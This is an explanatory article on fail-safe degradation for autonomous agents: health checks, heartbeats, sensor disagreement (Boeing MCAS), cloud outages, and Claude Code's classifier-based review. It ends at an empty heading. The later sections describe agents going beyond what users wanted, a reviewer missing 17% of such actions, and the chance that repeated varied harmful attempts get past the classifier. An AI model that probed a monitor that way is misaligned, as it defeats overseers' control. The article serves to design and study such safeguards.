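# Fail-safe degradation in autonomous systems: switching off autonomy when any component is unhealthy

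## What the rule says and where it comes from

Fail-safe degradation means designing autonomous systems to stop acting on their own when a part they depend on stops working. In its strictest form, the all-healthy rule, a system may take autonomous actions only while every one of its components is known to be healthy. An autonomous action is one the system takes without a person approving that particular action first. A component is any part the system depends on, such as a language model, a sensor, a paging service or a log store. When a component fails, or nobody can tell whether it has failed, the system stops and waits for people. Designers of robotaxis, aircraft, spacecraft and power grids must also decide what a machine should do when part of it breaks.

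For example, an AI agent that looks after a company's servers at night might depend on a language model to diagnose problems from measurements, a paging channel to alert the engineer on call, and a log store to record what the agent observes and does. At three in the morning, a web server runs short of memory, and a restart would probably fix it. Under the all-healthy rule, the agent may restart the server only if the model responds, the paging channel delivers alerts and the log store accepts writes. If the log store stops accepting writes, the agent keeps reading measurements and reporting what it finds, as far as the remaining components allow, but it changes nothing until an engineer approves the restart or does it by hand.

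Companies already sell agents much like this one. Microsoft's *Run modes*, part of the documentation for its Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running), describes an agent that has traced a slow application to high memory use. In review mode, the agent proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and waits for a person to approve or deny it. In autonomous mode, it restarts the application and reports afterwards. Microsoft also describes a read-only mode for agents that monitor and never act. People choose among these modes in advance, whereas the all-healthy rule would move an agent out of autonomous mode automatically, based on its health checks. These are tests of whether each component works, run repeatedly or just before an action.

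### The rule as a formula

Let M stand for "the model is known to be healthy", P for the same statement about the paging channel, L for the log store, and A for "autonomous action is allowed". The rule is then

A = M ∧ P ∧ L

where ∧ is the logical "and": A is true only when all three statements on the right are true. Three components that each either work or fail give eight possible combinations. One of them permits autonomous action and seven forbid it.

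The rule allows the system to act only if every component is known to be healthy, so it counts a component as unhealthy if its health check times out or its last result is, say, an hour old. A rule that allowed the system to act unless some component was known to have failed would give the same result whenever every check returned an answer, but a missing answer would not stop the system. Failures often produce no answer, because a crashed component seldom reports its own crash.

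*Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority* (2026), a preprint on agent software, uses the same idea to define an agent's authority to act. The agent has that authority only if three conditions all hold: every variable the authority depends on is observable, with uncertainty at or below a set threshold; no dependency further upstream is unresolved; and the system detects no violation of an invariant, a condition that should always hold. If any of these fails, the authority is undefined and the agent halts. The preprint gives each action its own list of dependencies, whereas the all-healthy rule has a single list for everything the agent might do. Separate lists make graded degradation possible, which means withdrawing only the autonomous actions that depend on what has failed.

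The formula should include only the components the agent depends on. If it also included the unhealthy web server that the agent is meant to repair, the agent could never repair anything. This distinction is harder to draw if the log store runs on the unhealthy server, because the rule then forbids the repair that would bring the log store back.

### Every component, or every function

"Every component must be healthy" has two readings, and they give different answers as soon as a system has spare parts. Suppose the company buys a second paging service, so that P1 sends alerts to a phone app and P2 sends text messages. On the literal reading, every component has to be healthy:

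A = M ∧ P1 ∧ P2 ∧ L

On the functional reading, every function, meaning every job that must get done, needs at least one healthy component able to do it:

A = M ∧ (P1 ∨ P2) ∧ L

where ∨ is the logical "or". If the phone app fails one night, the literal reading stops the agent although the engineer is still reachable by text. The functional reading lets it carry on.

The literal reading is stricter than the functional one, though the two are equivalent when the system has no spares. Under the literal reading, the failure of any spare halts the agent, so a company that adds a second paging service would get more stops. Many of these would be spurious, meaning that autonomy shuts down when nothing relevant is wrong. Under the functional reading, adding the second service reduces stops, because the agent can keep running when one of the two fails.

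The literal reading still has some advantages. Applying it requires only a list of parts. To apply the functional reading, someone must first establish that text messages can do the phone app's job and that the failure of a shared network connection won't disable both services. An agent that has lost its spare is also one failure away from being unable to reach anyone, and a cautious operator may want it to stop at that point.

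### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers have been loose with their terms for what a system does after a failure. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2022), Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues reviewed how car engineers use these terms. Some publications called a system fail-operational if it kept its full function despite a fault. Others used the word for a system that kept just enough function to reach a defined stopping state, and many gave no definition.

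The taxonomy uses four questions, in order, to distinguish five terms. Is there a fault? Can the system hold a safe state despite it? Does the system still provide its function? Does it perform at least as well as a fault-free system should, a level the taxonomy calls nominal performance?

| Term | Fault present | Safe state | Function provided | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | No | Yes | Yes | Nominal or better |
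| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nominal or better |
| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Below nominal |
| Fail-safe | Yes | Yes | No | Does not apply |
| Fail-unsafe | Yes | No | Either | Does not apply |

Stolte and colleagues' taxonomy defines a safe state as one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, defines it more narrowly, as an operating mode without unreasonable risk "in case of a failure". FAME's *Safe state* (2025), a glossary entry for automated driving, reproduces the ISO definition. The taxonomy omits the failure condition, so a system in normal working order can also be in a safe state.

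It also makes the safety of a state depend on the surroundings. A car that pulls over after a fault relies on other drivers to adapt to it. Similarly, a repair agent that does nothing at three in the morning is in a safe state only if someone else will attend to the server before serious harm follows. Applying the terms to servers stretches them, because harm in ISO 26262 means injury to people, not damage to property, while the harm from a bad restart is usually an outage or lost data. Stolte and colleagues expected their definitions to work outside the car industry, but they had not yet validated them in industrial development even within it.

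Each term applies to a particular combination of faults, not to a system in general. The taxonomy's example is an electronic steering system with two motors. Motor A develops a fault and cuts its own torque to zero. Motor A by itself is fail-safe, since it has given up its function in a defined way. Whether the steering is fail-operational or only fail-degraded depends on how much torque motor B can supply. The same reasoning applies to paging under the functional reading of the all-healthy rule. If the phone app fails and text messages carry the alerts, notification as a whole is fail-operational, whereas under the literal reading it doesn't matter what the text service can do.

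A label given to the whole system is invalid if the designers failed to cover even one combination of faults, and Stolte and colleagues concede that knowing every combination is hard. The all-healthy rule is attractive here because it gives the same response in all seven bad combinations, so its designers need not work out what the agent could still do in each. They do have to make sure that the response is safe in all seven, and that the mechanism that triggers it still works. The automated car, the taxonomy's other example, has a separate emergency-stop system with its own obstacle detection, and a selector that picks the normal or the emergency path according to the health of the subsystems. The selector itself has to be fail-operational. Likewise, the code that evaluates M ∧ P ∧ L in the repair agent has to keep running when the model, the paging channel and the log store do not.

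The phrase "fail-safe degradation" combines two of the five terms, and both apply. The agent is fail-safe with respect to autonomous repair because it stops repairing servers on its own. It is fail-degraded in its wider job of keeping servers running, because diagnosis continues but repairs go through people, which is slower.

### Fail closed and fail open

When a check cannot be made, a system that fails closed refuses the action, and one that fails open allows it. Treating a component whose health is unknown as unhealthy therefore means failing closed.

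Security engineers generally treat failing open as a defect. MITRE's *CWE-636*, an entry in a public catalogue of software and hardware weaknesses, defines it as a design that responds to an error by falling back to a less secure state than others available. One example is a network switch, which normally sends traffic only to the machine that should receive it. When the switch's address table overflows, it may start broadcasting everything, and an eavesdropper can cause the overflow on purpose. According to MITRE, designers fail open to keep the product working, and so keep administration and support costs down. Failing open can also be an accident. Zof's *Kill switches and circuit breakers* (2025), a blog post from a company that sells reliability agents, describes a policy check that times out while the request proceeds and a monitor that crashes while the automation keeps running.

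Failing closed and being fail-safe usually go together, but they can conflict. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* illustrates safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out and lets people inside leave in an emergency. If the door stayed locked whenever it could not verify who was pushing it, it would fail closed but could trap and kill people in a fire.

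### Interlocks and the default of refusal

The all-healthy rule comes partly from machine design. An interlock is a device that prevents a machine from running unless some condition holds, for instance that the guard over a blade is shut. In a common arrangement, a small electric current passes in series through the guard switch, the emergency-stop button and any other safety contacts, and holds closed the relay that powers the motor. The series wiring acts as a logical "and", since the motor can run only when every contact is closed. If a worker opens the guard, the current stops, the relay opens and the motor loses power. A cut wire or a dead power supply also stops the motor, so losing information about the guard has the same effect as opening it. Zof cites two similar designs, a railway signal that shows red when it loses power and a pneumatic brake that engages when it loses pressure.

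The rule's other root is in computer security. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information, on a page reprinted in Levchenko's lecture slides, *Principles* (2017). One was "fail-safe defaults", which they credited to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier. Under this principle, a system should refuse access unless it can establish that the conditions for permitting it are met. They argued that the designers of a large system will fail to think some objects through properly, so refusing access by default is safer. They also argued that a faulty mechanism that grants permission tends to err by refusing access, which people notice quickly, while one that lists exclusions tends to err by allowing access, which can go unnoticed in ordinary use.

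In *SoK*, a review of 148 papers on safe and secure defaults, Ruohonen (2024) observes that the principle can be generalized by replacing "access" with another suitable noun. Using "autonomous action" gives something very close to the all-healthy rule. Microsoft already applies a version of it. By default, its Azure SRE Agent changes nothing in a customer's cloud resources without explicit human approval, according to Microsoft's *What's New in Azure SRE Agent*. Ruohonen found little research on how the principle applies to AI in the two publishers' libraries he searched. He classified only one paper under artificial intelligence, and he suspected it of containing "tortured phrases", garbled wording that can indicate machine-paraphrased text.

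Saltzer and Schroeder's second reason, that people quickly notice a wrongful refusal, is also weaker for autonomous systems. A user who cannot open a file complains within minutes, but if an agent declines to restart a server at three in the morning because its paging channel is down, the people who could step in may sleep through the problem.

### Why reasoning, notification and logging

The argument for stopping when any one of the three components fails is based on their separate functions. Reasoning lets the agent choose well. Without a working model, it cannot tell a server that needs a restart from one that a restart would damage. Notification lets people step in while there is still something to prevent. Logging lets them reconstruct afterwards what the agent did, and repair it. Writers on autonomous software ask for similar safeguards. *Can AI autonomously build, operate, and use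 the entire data stack?* (2025) calls for rules on when agents should request human help, fail-safe ways to deactivate them, and records of their internal decisions. *Soei* (2026) notes that a person who approves each step is also the last line of defence. It argues that once agents deploy changes without that person, a record has to show which agent made a change, on whose instruction, and what independent evidence there is that the change works. These are reasons to build all three components into an autonomous system, but the all-healthy rule needs the stronger premise that losing any one of them, even for a few minutes while the other two work perfectly, makes every autonomous action too risky.

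## How a system decides whether it is healthy

Switching off autonomy when any component is unhealthy works only as well as the system's information about its own components. Some health checks show only that a program is running, while others show that the component has just done its job. Stronger checks usually use more resources and are harder to repeat every few seconds.

### Four kinds of check

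The weakest check is whether the component's process is running. A stronger check sends the component a request and waits for any reply. A third, stronger still, sends a test case with a known answer and checks that the reply matches. The strongest confirms that the component has just done its real job from end to end. For the log store, the four checks would be to find the storage program among the running processes, get a reply from it, write a test record and read it back, and find the record of the agent's latest repair through the search page that engineers use. The language model is harder to check because it can answer a test question correctly and still reason badly about an unfamiliar fault.

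Software companies sort checks in a similar way. AWS's guide *Choosing the right health check with Elastic Load Balancing* lists liveness, local and dependency checks. Lumigo's *Amazon Builders Library in focus 6 implementing health checks* explains that a liveness check tests for a running process or a basic connection, a local check tests resources such as disk space, and a dependency check tests whether the program can work with the other services it needs. Lumigo adds a fourth method, which looks for servers that behave differently from the rest of the fleet.

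Health checks often test only liveness by default. According to Microsoft's *Health checks*, the basic configuration in its web framework reports only whether an application can process requests, and tests no dependency unless a developer adds a check for it. But Millikin, in *Health checking*, argues that services become unhealthy far more often because of a dependency than because of an internal problem. If so, the default check misses most of the problems that make services unhealthy.

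For example, each of the weaker checks on the paging channel can pass while pages go undelivered. Suppose a small program on the agent's machine sends alerts to a paging company, which then calls the engineer's phone. If the program's password has expired, the program can still be running while the paging company rejects every alert.

Checking that the paging company answers would catch the expired password, but an answer may mean only that the alert has joined a queue. PagerDuty's *August 28 Kafka Outages* (2025) describes how a programming error exhausted the memory of the paging company's internal message queue. Over 209 minutes, about 23% of notifications arrived five or more minutes late, although PagerDuty lost none of them. At the peak, it rejected about 95% of incoming events for 38 minutes, which a simple request would have revealed. For much of the remaining time, the same request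 could have succeeded while pages waited in the queue.

A test case can also miss a failure because it doesn't reach the part that failed. For example, an operator might feed the monitoring software a false reading of high memory use and check that it triggers an alert. That test would have passed at Datadog, a monitoring company, on 10 April 2026, while its customers received no pages. Datadog's *Notifications to Pagerduty, VictorOps, Slack, Webhook, Microsoft Teams and OpsGenie* (2026) reports that its software kept evaluating alert conditions normally for about an hour while deliveries to PagerDuty and other services failed. Datadog never resent the queued PagerDuty pages because people could no longer usefully act on them.

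For these reasons, the guidance from Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system, recommends a single test that alerts get all the way to email rather than separate alerts on each program along the route. One way to run such a test is to keep an alert firing all the time and have an outside service notify people when it stops arriving, as Prometheus Operator's *Watchdog* describes. *Watchdog* lists likely causes that include bad credentials, a wrong address and a firewall, all of which can block alerts while every program keeps running. To test delivery, the alert has to take the same route as real alerts. Yellowbrick's *Always Firing Alerts* describes a database product that sends a similar alert to a "null receiver", which discards it. This can reveal a fault in the alert rules but not in delivery.

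The repair agent could send a test page every five minutes, through its usual account, to a spare phone that automatically confirms receipt. This would catch all the failures described so far, but not a wrong number for the on-call engineer or a phone set to silent. Only a reply from the engineer rules those out, and it is unreasonable to expect one every five minutes all night. A good compromise is to run the automatic test often and ask the engineer to acknowledge one page at the start of each shift.

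The paging company's public status page is a poor substitute for any of these tests. PagerDuty's automation failed to update its page for the first two hours of the August outage. Datadog posted its first notice 72 minutes after deliveries began to fail.

Software often combines health checks with a logical "and", as the all-healthy rule does. *Health checks for microservices*, from the documentation for the Java server Open Liberty, says that a service reports "UP" only if every configured check succeeds. An "UP" status therefore doesn't rule out faults that no configured check tests for.

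### Heartbeats and missed signals

A component with a heartbeat sends a signal at regular intervals, and a monitor checks for missing signals. Aldecoa's *Health Check and Heartbeat* recommends heartbeats for long-running AI agents and presumes that a service is degraded if it sends nothing within its declared interval. Waiting for several missed signals reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real failures.

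Suppose a component sends a signal every T seconds and the monitor declares it failed after k misses in a row. Detection then takes between (k − 1)T and kT seconds, ignoring the signal's travel time. The delay is longest when the component fails just after sending a signal, and shortest when it fails just before one is due, because the first miss then comes almost immediately.

A false alarm happens when the component is fine but the network loses k signals in a row. If the network loses each signal with probability p, independently of the others, it loses all of a given run of k signals with probability pᵏ. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the expected number of false alarms per day is roughly

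(86,400 / T) × pᵏ

With a signal every 10 seconds and a loss rate of 1%, this gives:

| Misses allowed (k) | Time to detect a real failure | Chance of losing a given run | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–10 s | 1 in 100 | About 86 a day |
| 2 | 10–20 s | 1 in 10,000 | Nearly one a day |
| 3 | 20–30 s | 1 in a million | One in about four months |
| 4 | 30–40 s | 1 in 100 million | One in about 32 years |

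On these figures, waiting ten more seconds makes false alarms a hundred times rarer. In real networks, waiting helps much less because losses are not independent. A network switch that restarts loses every signal until the restart finishes. An overloaded computer that sends one signal late will probably send the next one late too. In PagerDuty's outage, servers ran short of memory and slowed down trying to free it, and the problem spread from one server to the whole cluster. A fault like that can delay signals from many components at once.

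Even modest clustering of losses makes false alarms much more frequent. Suppose the network still loses 1% of signals overall, but after each loss it has a 50% chance of losing the next signal. Losses then come in runs that average two signals, which makes about 43 runs a day. A quarter of those runs last at least three signals, so k = 3 gives about eleven false alarms a day instead of one in four months, and raising k to 4 only halves that number.

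Choosing k from the longest routine network interruption is therefore safer than choosing it from pᵏ. A switch that takes 35 seconds to restart can block up to four signals. The monitor would then need k = 5 to avoid a false alarm, and a real failure could go undetected for up to 50 seconds.

A heartbeat is also a fairly weak check, because it shows only that the part of the program that sends heartbeats still works. If that part runs separately from the main work, it may keep sending signals after the main work has frozen. Aldecoa points out that the part that sends heartbeats can also crash while the service itself is fine.

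### When two sensors disagree

A component can send regular signals and still give wrong answers. A second sensor that measures the same quantity gives the system a reading to compare, as in the redesigned Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX. MCAS is software that automatically moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. It operates when a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, becomes high. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, made the control column feel lighter near a stall than regulations allow.

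The original MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX acted on a single angle-of-attack sensor. While a faulty sensor kept reading high, MCAS pushed the nose down, according to the US aviation regulator's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020). Each time the pilot corrected the trim with the electric switches and released them, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing a total of 346 people. The FAA identified erroneous data from a single sensor as a safety issue that the redesign had to address.

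A data unit on the aircraft tests each of these sensors' electrical circuits and labels the reading "valid" if the circuit is sound. A bent vane or a miscalibrated sensor can have a sound circuit, so the unit can still label its wrong readings "valid". The FAA calls these readings "valid erroneous" and gives the Lion Air sensor, which an earlier repair had left miscalibrated, as an example.

In the redesign, each flight control computer receives readings from both the left and the right sensor. It uses them only if they differ by 5.5 degrees or less. If they differ by more for a specified duration, the software disables MCAS and the related Speed Trim function for the rest of the flight. The comparison starts once the pilots retract the flaps. Boeing based the threshold on sensor tolerances and the normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. A lower threshold would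 disable MCAS when nothing was wrong, and a higher one would let more bad readings through.

Errors smaller than 5.5 degrees can still pass. To limit small errors from an oscillating reading, the software uses the median of the two current readings and the value it chose last time. In case MCAS activates wrongly, Boeing also limited the new version to one nose-down command per episode of high angle of attack, which can move the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees.

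When two sensors disagree, the computer cannot determine which one is wrong. Switching MCAS off is acceptable because a pilot is already flying and the aircraft does not normally operate in the conditions where MCAS is needed. If the aircraft had needed MCAS at all times, Boeing would have had to find a way to keep it running.

The redesigned MCAS is less strict than the all-healthy rule. If the data unit detects an electrical failure in one sensor, the computer drops that sensor and MCAS continues with the other. The FAA accepts this because it keeps the function available and because it considers a second independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. Read literally, the all-healthy rule would switch MCAS off in this case too. The designers distinguished between a sensor known to have failed, which the computer can safely ignore, and two sensors of which either might be wrong.

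Pilots also get an "AOA DISAGREE" warning when the two readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. On the original MAX, this warning worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack gauge. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, an airworthiness directive made both the new flight control software and the warning mandatory. When the readings differ by between 5.5 and 10 degrees, MCAS can switch off without the AOA DISAGREE warning, but a different light indicates that speed trim has failed.

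The repair agent could compare readings in the same way. The web server reports its own memory use, and the physical machine hosting it can report a second figure. If one shows 95% and the other 40%, the agent has no good reason to restart anything. Like Boeing, the operator would have to choose a tolerance by measuring how much two healthy readings normally differ.

Agreement between readings is weaker evidence of health than disagreement is of a fault. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on engineering robots and other machines that act physically, warns that several sensors may share clocks, calibration procedures, processors or power supplies. A fault in any of these can make all the sensors wrong in the same way. Similarly, the two memory figures could agree and both be wrong if the same faulty program collected both.

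### Silent failures and stale readings

Designers often prepare for a component that stops responding but not for one that returns wrong responses. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), an account of a large cloud outage on 19 and 20 October 2025, includes an example. The website where customers open support cases depends on another system for account information. AWS had designed the website to bypass that system if its responses were unsuccessful. During the outage, the system returned invalid responses instead, so the website did not bypass it and blocked legitimate customers for almost three hours.

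Gradual faults are even harder to detect because each reading looks plausible. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends watching for trends such as repeated replanning, increasingly long task times, or more frequent human intervention. Together, these can reveal that a safety margin is shrinking, even though none is a failure in itself. For the repair agent, a rising number of restarts that fail to fix the problem might be such a sign, even if every health check passes.

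A reading can also be correct when taken but out of date when the agent uses it. If the memory reporter on the web server crashes, the agent may keep receiving its last reading of 95%. The agent could then restart the server repeatedly, long after memory use had returned to normal. The usual defence is to timestamp every reading and reject any older than a set limit. According to the survey, designers should state this limit explicitly, together with how long a command stays valid and how often the monitor runs. The timestamp has to record when the sensor took the measurement, since a collection program can put a new timestamp on an old value.

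### The gap between the check and the action

Even a recent, accurate health check result can become false before the system acts on it. In Aldecoa's example, a database fails at 2:00 a.m., and at 2:01 an AI agent starts a job that needs it. A check at the start of the job would have found the failure and let the agent wait or use a substitute. If the database had failed at 2:02 instead, the same check would have passed and the job would have stalled halfway.

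The AWS outage began with an outdated check. DynamoDB, an AWS database service, relies on DNS, which translates names into network addresses. One program regularly writes a new plan listing the addresses to use. Three copies of a second program, called an enactor, each pick up the latest plan and apply it to one service endpoint after another. Before starting, an enactor checks once that its plan is newer than the one already in place.

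On 19 October, one enactor passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays. While it was delayed, a second enactor applied a much newer plan to every endpoint and began deleting old plans. The delayed enactor then reached DynamoDB's regional endpoint and overwrote the newer plan with its old one. The second enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan while it was in use, which removed every address for the endpoint. New connections to DynamoDB in that region failed for nearly three hours, and engineers had to repair the records by hand.

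The enactor's check gave the right answer when it ran, but it ran only once, at the start of a job that could take much longer than usual. Checking again before each endpoint would have shortened the time between the check and the change. A stronger fix is to make the check and the change a single step, so that the address system rejects any plan older than the one it holds. A person's approval can also become outdated before the change is made.

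The repair agent cannot close the gap completely, because a restart takes time. Suppose its heartbeats take up to 30 seconds to reveal a dead paging channel and a restart takes 60 seconds. If the channel fails at any point in that 90-second window, the agent will still carry out at least part of the restart without it. If the channel fails once every 30 days on average, the chance of a failure in that window is about 1 in 29,000. But that figure assumes that the paging failure is unrelated to the server's trouble. If one network fault causes both, the agent is most likely to lose its paging channel just when it needs to restart the server.

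*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that a system should monitor the conditions for its permission to act throughout execution, rather than check them only once at startup. For the repair agent, this works well between the steps of a long repair. It helps less during a restart, because abandoning the restart halfway may leave the server worse off than finishing it.

### When the monitor fails

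The monitor is also software, and the AWS outage shows how much damage it can do when it fails. AWS's load balancers spread network traffic over many servers, and a separate health-check system removes unhealthy ones from service. On the morning of 20 October, that system began using newly started machines before their network settings had fully arrived. Some checks failed even though the servers they tested were healthy. The results kept switching between failing and healthy, so the system repeatedly removed servers and put them back.

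The switching added to the health-check system's load and slowed its checks, which triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Engineers detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. and fixed it at 9:36 by turning off the automatic failover, which let healthy servers return to service. AWS has since planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

In effect, the engineers made the load balancer fail open. Lumigo's summary includes a comment in favour of doing this whenever an entire fleet looks unhealthy, on the grounds that the operator is in trouble anyway and the system might as well keep running in case the alarm is false. This makes sense for a load balancer, because removing every server guarantees an outage. If all three of the repair agent's components seem to fail at once, the monitor may well be at fault, but stopping the agent only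 delays the repair, provided someone is available to do it.

A monitor that gets stuck on "healthy" is dangerous for the agent. Suppose the monitor writes its results to a file and crashes just after recording that the paging channel works. The agent would read "healthy" from that file all night, even if the channel later failed. Giving each result an expiry time solves this, because a dead monitor's last result then becomes "unknown", which the all-healthy rule treats as unhealthy. The always-firing alert works on the same principle, with a service outside the monitored system treating the alert's absence as an alarm.

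Designers can also test the monitor directly. The redesigned 737 MAX has a second monitor that compares the stabilizer commands from two flight control computers. If the commands differ for a total of one second, one computer can block the other's commands. According to the FAA, the software tests the switches used for blocking each time the computers power up and after every landing. Without this test, a broken switch could go unnoticed until it was needed.

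*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists several ways in which monitors fail: incomplete coverage, stale information, incorrect thresholds, service interruption and alert overload. PagerDuty's engineers experienced alert overload during the August outage, when 18 of their 19 high-urgency pages concerned a lower-priority service and they missed important signals about the main one. The survey concludes that designers must specify how a monitor behaves when it fails, but doesn't include this among the five things it says to specify for every monitored condition. The table below applies those five to the paging channel and adds the monitor's failure as a sixth. The values are illustrative.

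| What to specify | Example for the paging channel |
|---|---|
| Assumption | An alert reaches the on-call engineer's phone within one minute |
| Signal and update rate | A test page to a spare phone every five minutes |
| Threshold | Two test pages in a row without confirmation |
| Response and deadline | Begin no new repairs, within ten seconds |
| Who confirms or resolves the event | The on-call engineer |
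| If the monitor itself fails | The last result expires after eleven minutes and counts as unhealthy |

With the values in the table, the agent could keep making repairs for more than ten minutes with no way to reach anyone. This would happen if the channel failed just after a successful test, because the next two test pages would go out five and ten minutes later. Testing every minute would shorten that period to a little over two minutes but would send 1,440 test pages a day.

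The survey also requires local protection to keep working when central monitoring or remote services fail. The code that withholds permission from the repair agent should therefore run on the agent's own machine, where it can block a restart even if the network is down.

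## When the system cannot reason or have its reasoning checked

The formula A = M ∧ P ∧ L has one term for the model, but some agents use two models. One chooses the actions, and a second, the reviewer, judges them before they run. Either can fail without the other. If the repair agent's acting model stops responding, the agent can no longer diagnose an unfamiliar fault. If the reviewer stops responding, the agent can still diagnose the fault and choose a restart, but nothing checks that choice. With R for "the reviewer is known to be healthy", the rule becomes

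A = M ∧ R ∧ P ∧ L

### Two arguments for stopping

The argument for stopping when the acting model is unavailable runs as follows:

1. Without the model, any action the system still takes follows a fixed rule that someone wrote in advance.
2. A fixed rule is safe only in the conditions its author wrote it for.
3. Without the model, the system cannot tell whether those conditions hold.
4. Therefore, without the model, the system should take no autonomous actions.

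Suppose a fixed rule restarts any web server whose memory use stays above 95% for ten minutes. The rule is meant to catch programs that leak memory. One night a large data import legitimately needs that much memory, and the restart destroys hours of work. A model might have detected the import in the list of running programs.

The third premise is the weakest, because ordinary code can often test a rule's conditions. The rule's author could add the conditions that no import is running and that a second server is handling traffic. *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* (2026), a preprint on safety checks for agents that manage computer systems, concedes that language models are the wrong tool for small, one-step incidents with clean signals, such as the failure of a database's lead server, where a fixed program is faster, cheaper and more reliable.

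The argument also restricts agents less than it seems to, because an agent with no fixed rules to fall back on does nothing once its model is gone, even without a rule telling it to stop. The remaining danger is half-finished work. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, retries most failed requests to its model up to ten times. According to Anthropic's error reference, it does not repeat a request that fails after the model has issued a complete command, because the same command could run twice. Instead, it runs the command and continues from the result. A repair agent without this precaution could restart a server again just as it was coming back.

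The argument for stopping when the reviewer is unavailable has different premises:

1. Some of the actions that the acting model chooses would do serious harm.
2. The reviewer blocks a useful share of them, and nothing else would block them in time.
3. Waiting does less harm than running such actions unreviewed.
4. Therefore, actions that need review should not run while the reviewer is unavailable.

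This conclusion covers only the actions that need review, so the agent could keep reading measurements. Some evidence supports the second premise. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a test of the company's reviewer on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them. Without it, all 52 would have gone through, about six times as many, although 52 cases are too few to estimate that ratio precisely.

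### Claude Code without a verdict

Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In its auto mode, now the default for interactive sessions, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's documentation on permission modes describes a fixed order of decisions. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which determine, with some exceptions, whether it allows a matching action, refuses it or asks the user. It then approves read-only actions and most edits to files in the working directory. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, which by default blocks production deployments, mass deletions in cloud storage and changes to shared infrastructure, among other things.

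Because the user's rules are applied first, a command the user has already allowed usually runs without review. If the repair agent ran on Claude Code and its operator had allowed the exact command that restarts the web server, the restart would go ahead even during a classifier outage. Auto mode suspends very broad rules, such as one allowing every shell command, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

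The review can happen on Anthropic's server or through separate requests that Claude Code sends to a classifier model. If the server does not review a session at all, Claude Code switches to its own requests. If the server reviews the session but returns no verdict on one of its actions, perhaps because the check timed out, Claude Code denies that action. Claude Code's own requests go to Claude Sonnet 5 by default. If that model is unavailable from the provider, the substitute is usually the same model that is choosing the actions. The review then continues, but the reviewer is likely to miss the same problems as the acting model.

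Claude Code counts refusals and missing verdicts separately. It pauses auto mode and brings back manual prompts after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, and auto mode resumes if the user approves the prompted action. After ten responses in a row without a verdict from the server, it stops the turn (the agent's current stretch of work), and the count restarts when the user sends another message. Separate counts make sense because a classifier that keeps blocking actions is still working, and Anthropic usually explains the blocks as a lack of context about the user's infrastructure, which a person can supply. Repeated missing verdicts are more likely to come from a problem with the connection or the server.

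Returning control to people does not guarantee a better review. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they were not working on their own projects. An engineer who receives a single restart request is also in a different position from someone clicking through dozens of prompts. Even so, the figures weaken the assumption that stopping to ask a person always makes a system safer.

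Developers start an unattended run with a command that carries out an instruction without a conversation, so nobody is there to approve actions. Current versions deny any action that would need approval unless the developer chooses auto mode or sets up another form of approval. The table compares how auto mode behaves with and without a person present.

| Event | Person present | Unattended run |
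|---|---|---|
| The classifier blocks one action | The action does not run and the model receives the reason | Same |
| Three blocks in a row, or 20 in total | Manual prompts return | The action does not run and the run continues |
| The server gives no verdict on an action | Claude Code denies the action | Same |
| Ten responses in a row without a server verdict | The turn ends with a warning | The run ends with an error |
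| The conversation is too long for Claude Code's own classifier request, and Claude Code cannot shorten it | The user gets a prompt for that action | The action does not run and the run continues |

An unattended run therefore continues after repeated refusals but stops if the classifier repeatedly fails to return a verdict. In Anthropic's earlier account of the design, the process terminated at the refusal threshold. Continuing lets the agent look for a safer method, as Anthropic intends, but it also gives the classifier more chances to miss a harmful action. If the classifier missed 17% of harmful actions and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one getting through would be 43% over three attempts and 84% over ten. These figures are too high for near-identical attempts, which tend to get the same verdict, but are more realistic for an agent that tries a different harmful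 method each time.

Anthropic chose instead to let the review of finished work fail open. Claude Code can hand part of a task to a subagent, a separate agent with its own instructions. The classifier reviews the task before the subagent starts, the subagent's actions as it works, and finally the completed work and report. If the classifier is unavailable for this last review, the parent agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it.

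By that point the subagent's actions have happened, and withholding its report would not undo them. The main remaining danger is that the subagent read hostile text and its report passes the instructions in that text to the parent. Any deletion or deployment the parent then attempted would normally need its own verdict, and Claude Code would deny it while the classifier was down. The parent's file edits and user-approved commands are not protected this way.

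The all-healthy rule would be stricter than any of this. It would stop Claude Code from editing files in its working directory as soon as the classifier failed, even though a working classifier does not review most of those edits.

### Switching to another model

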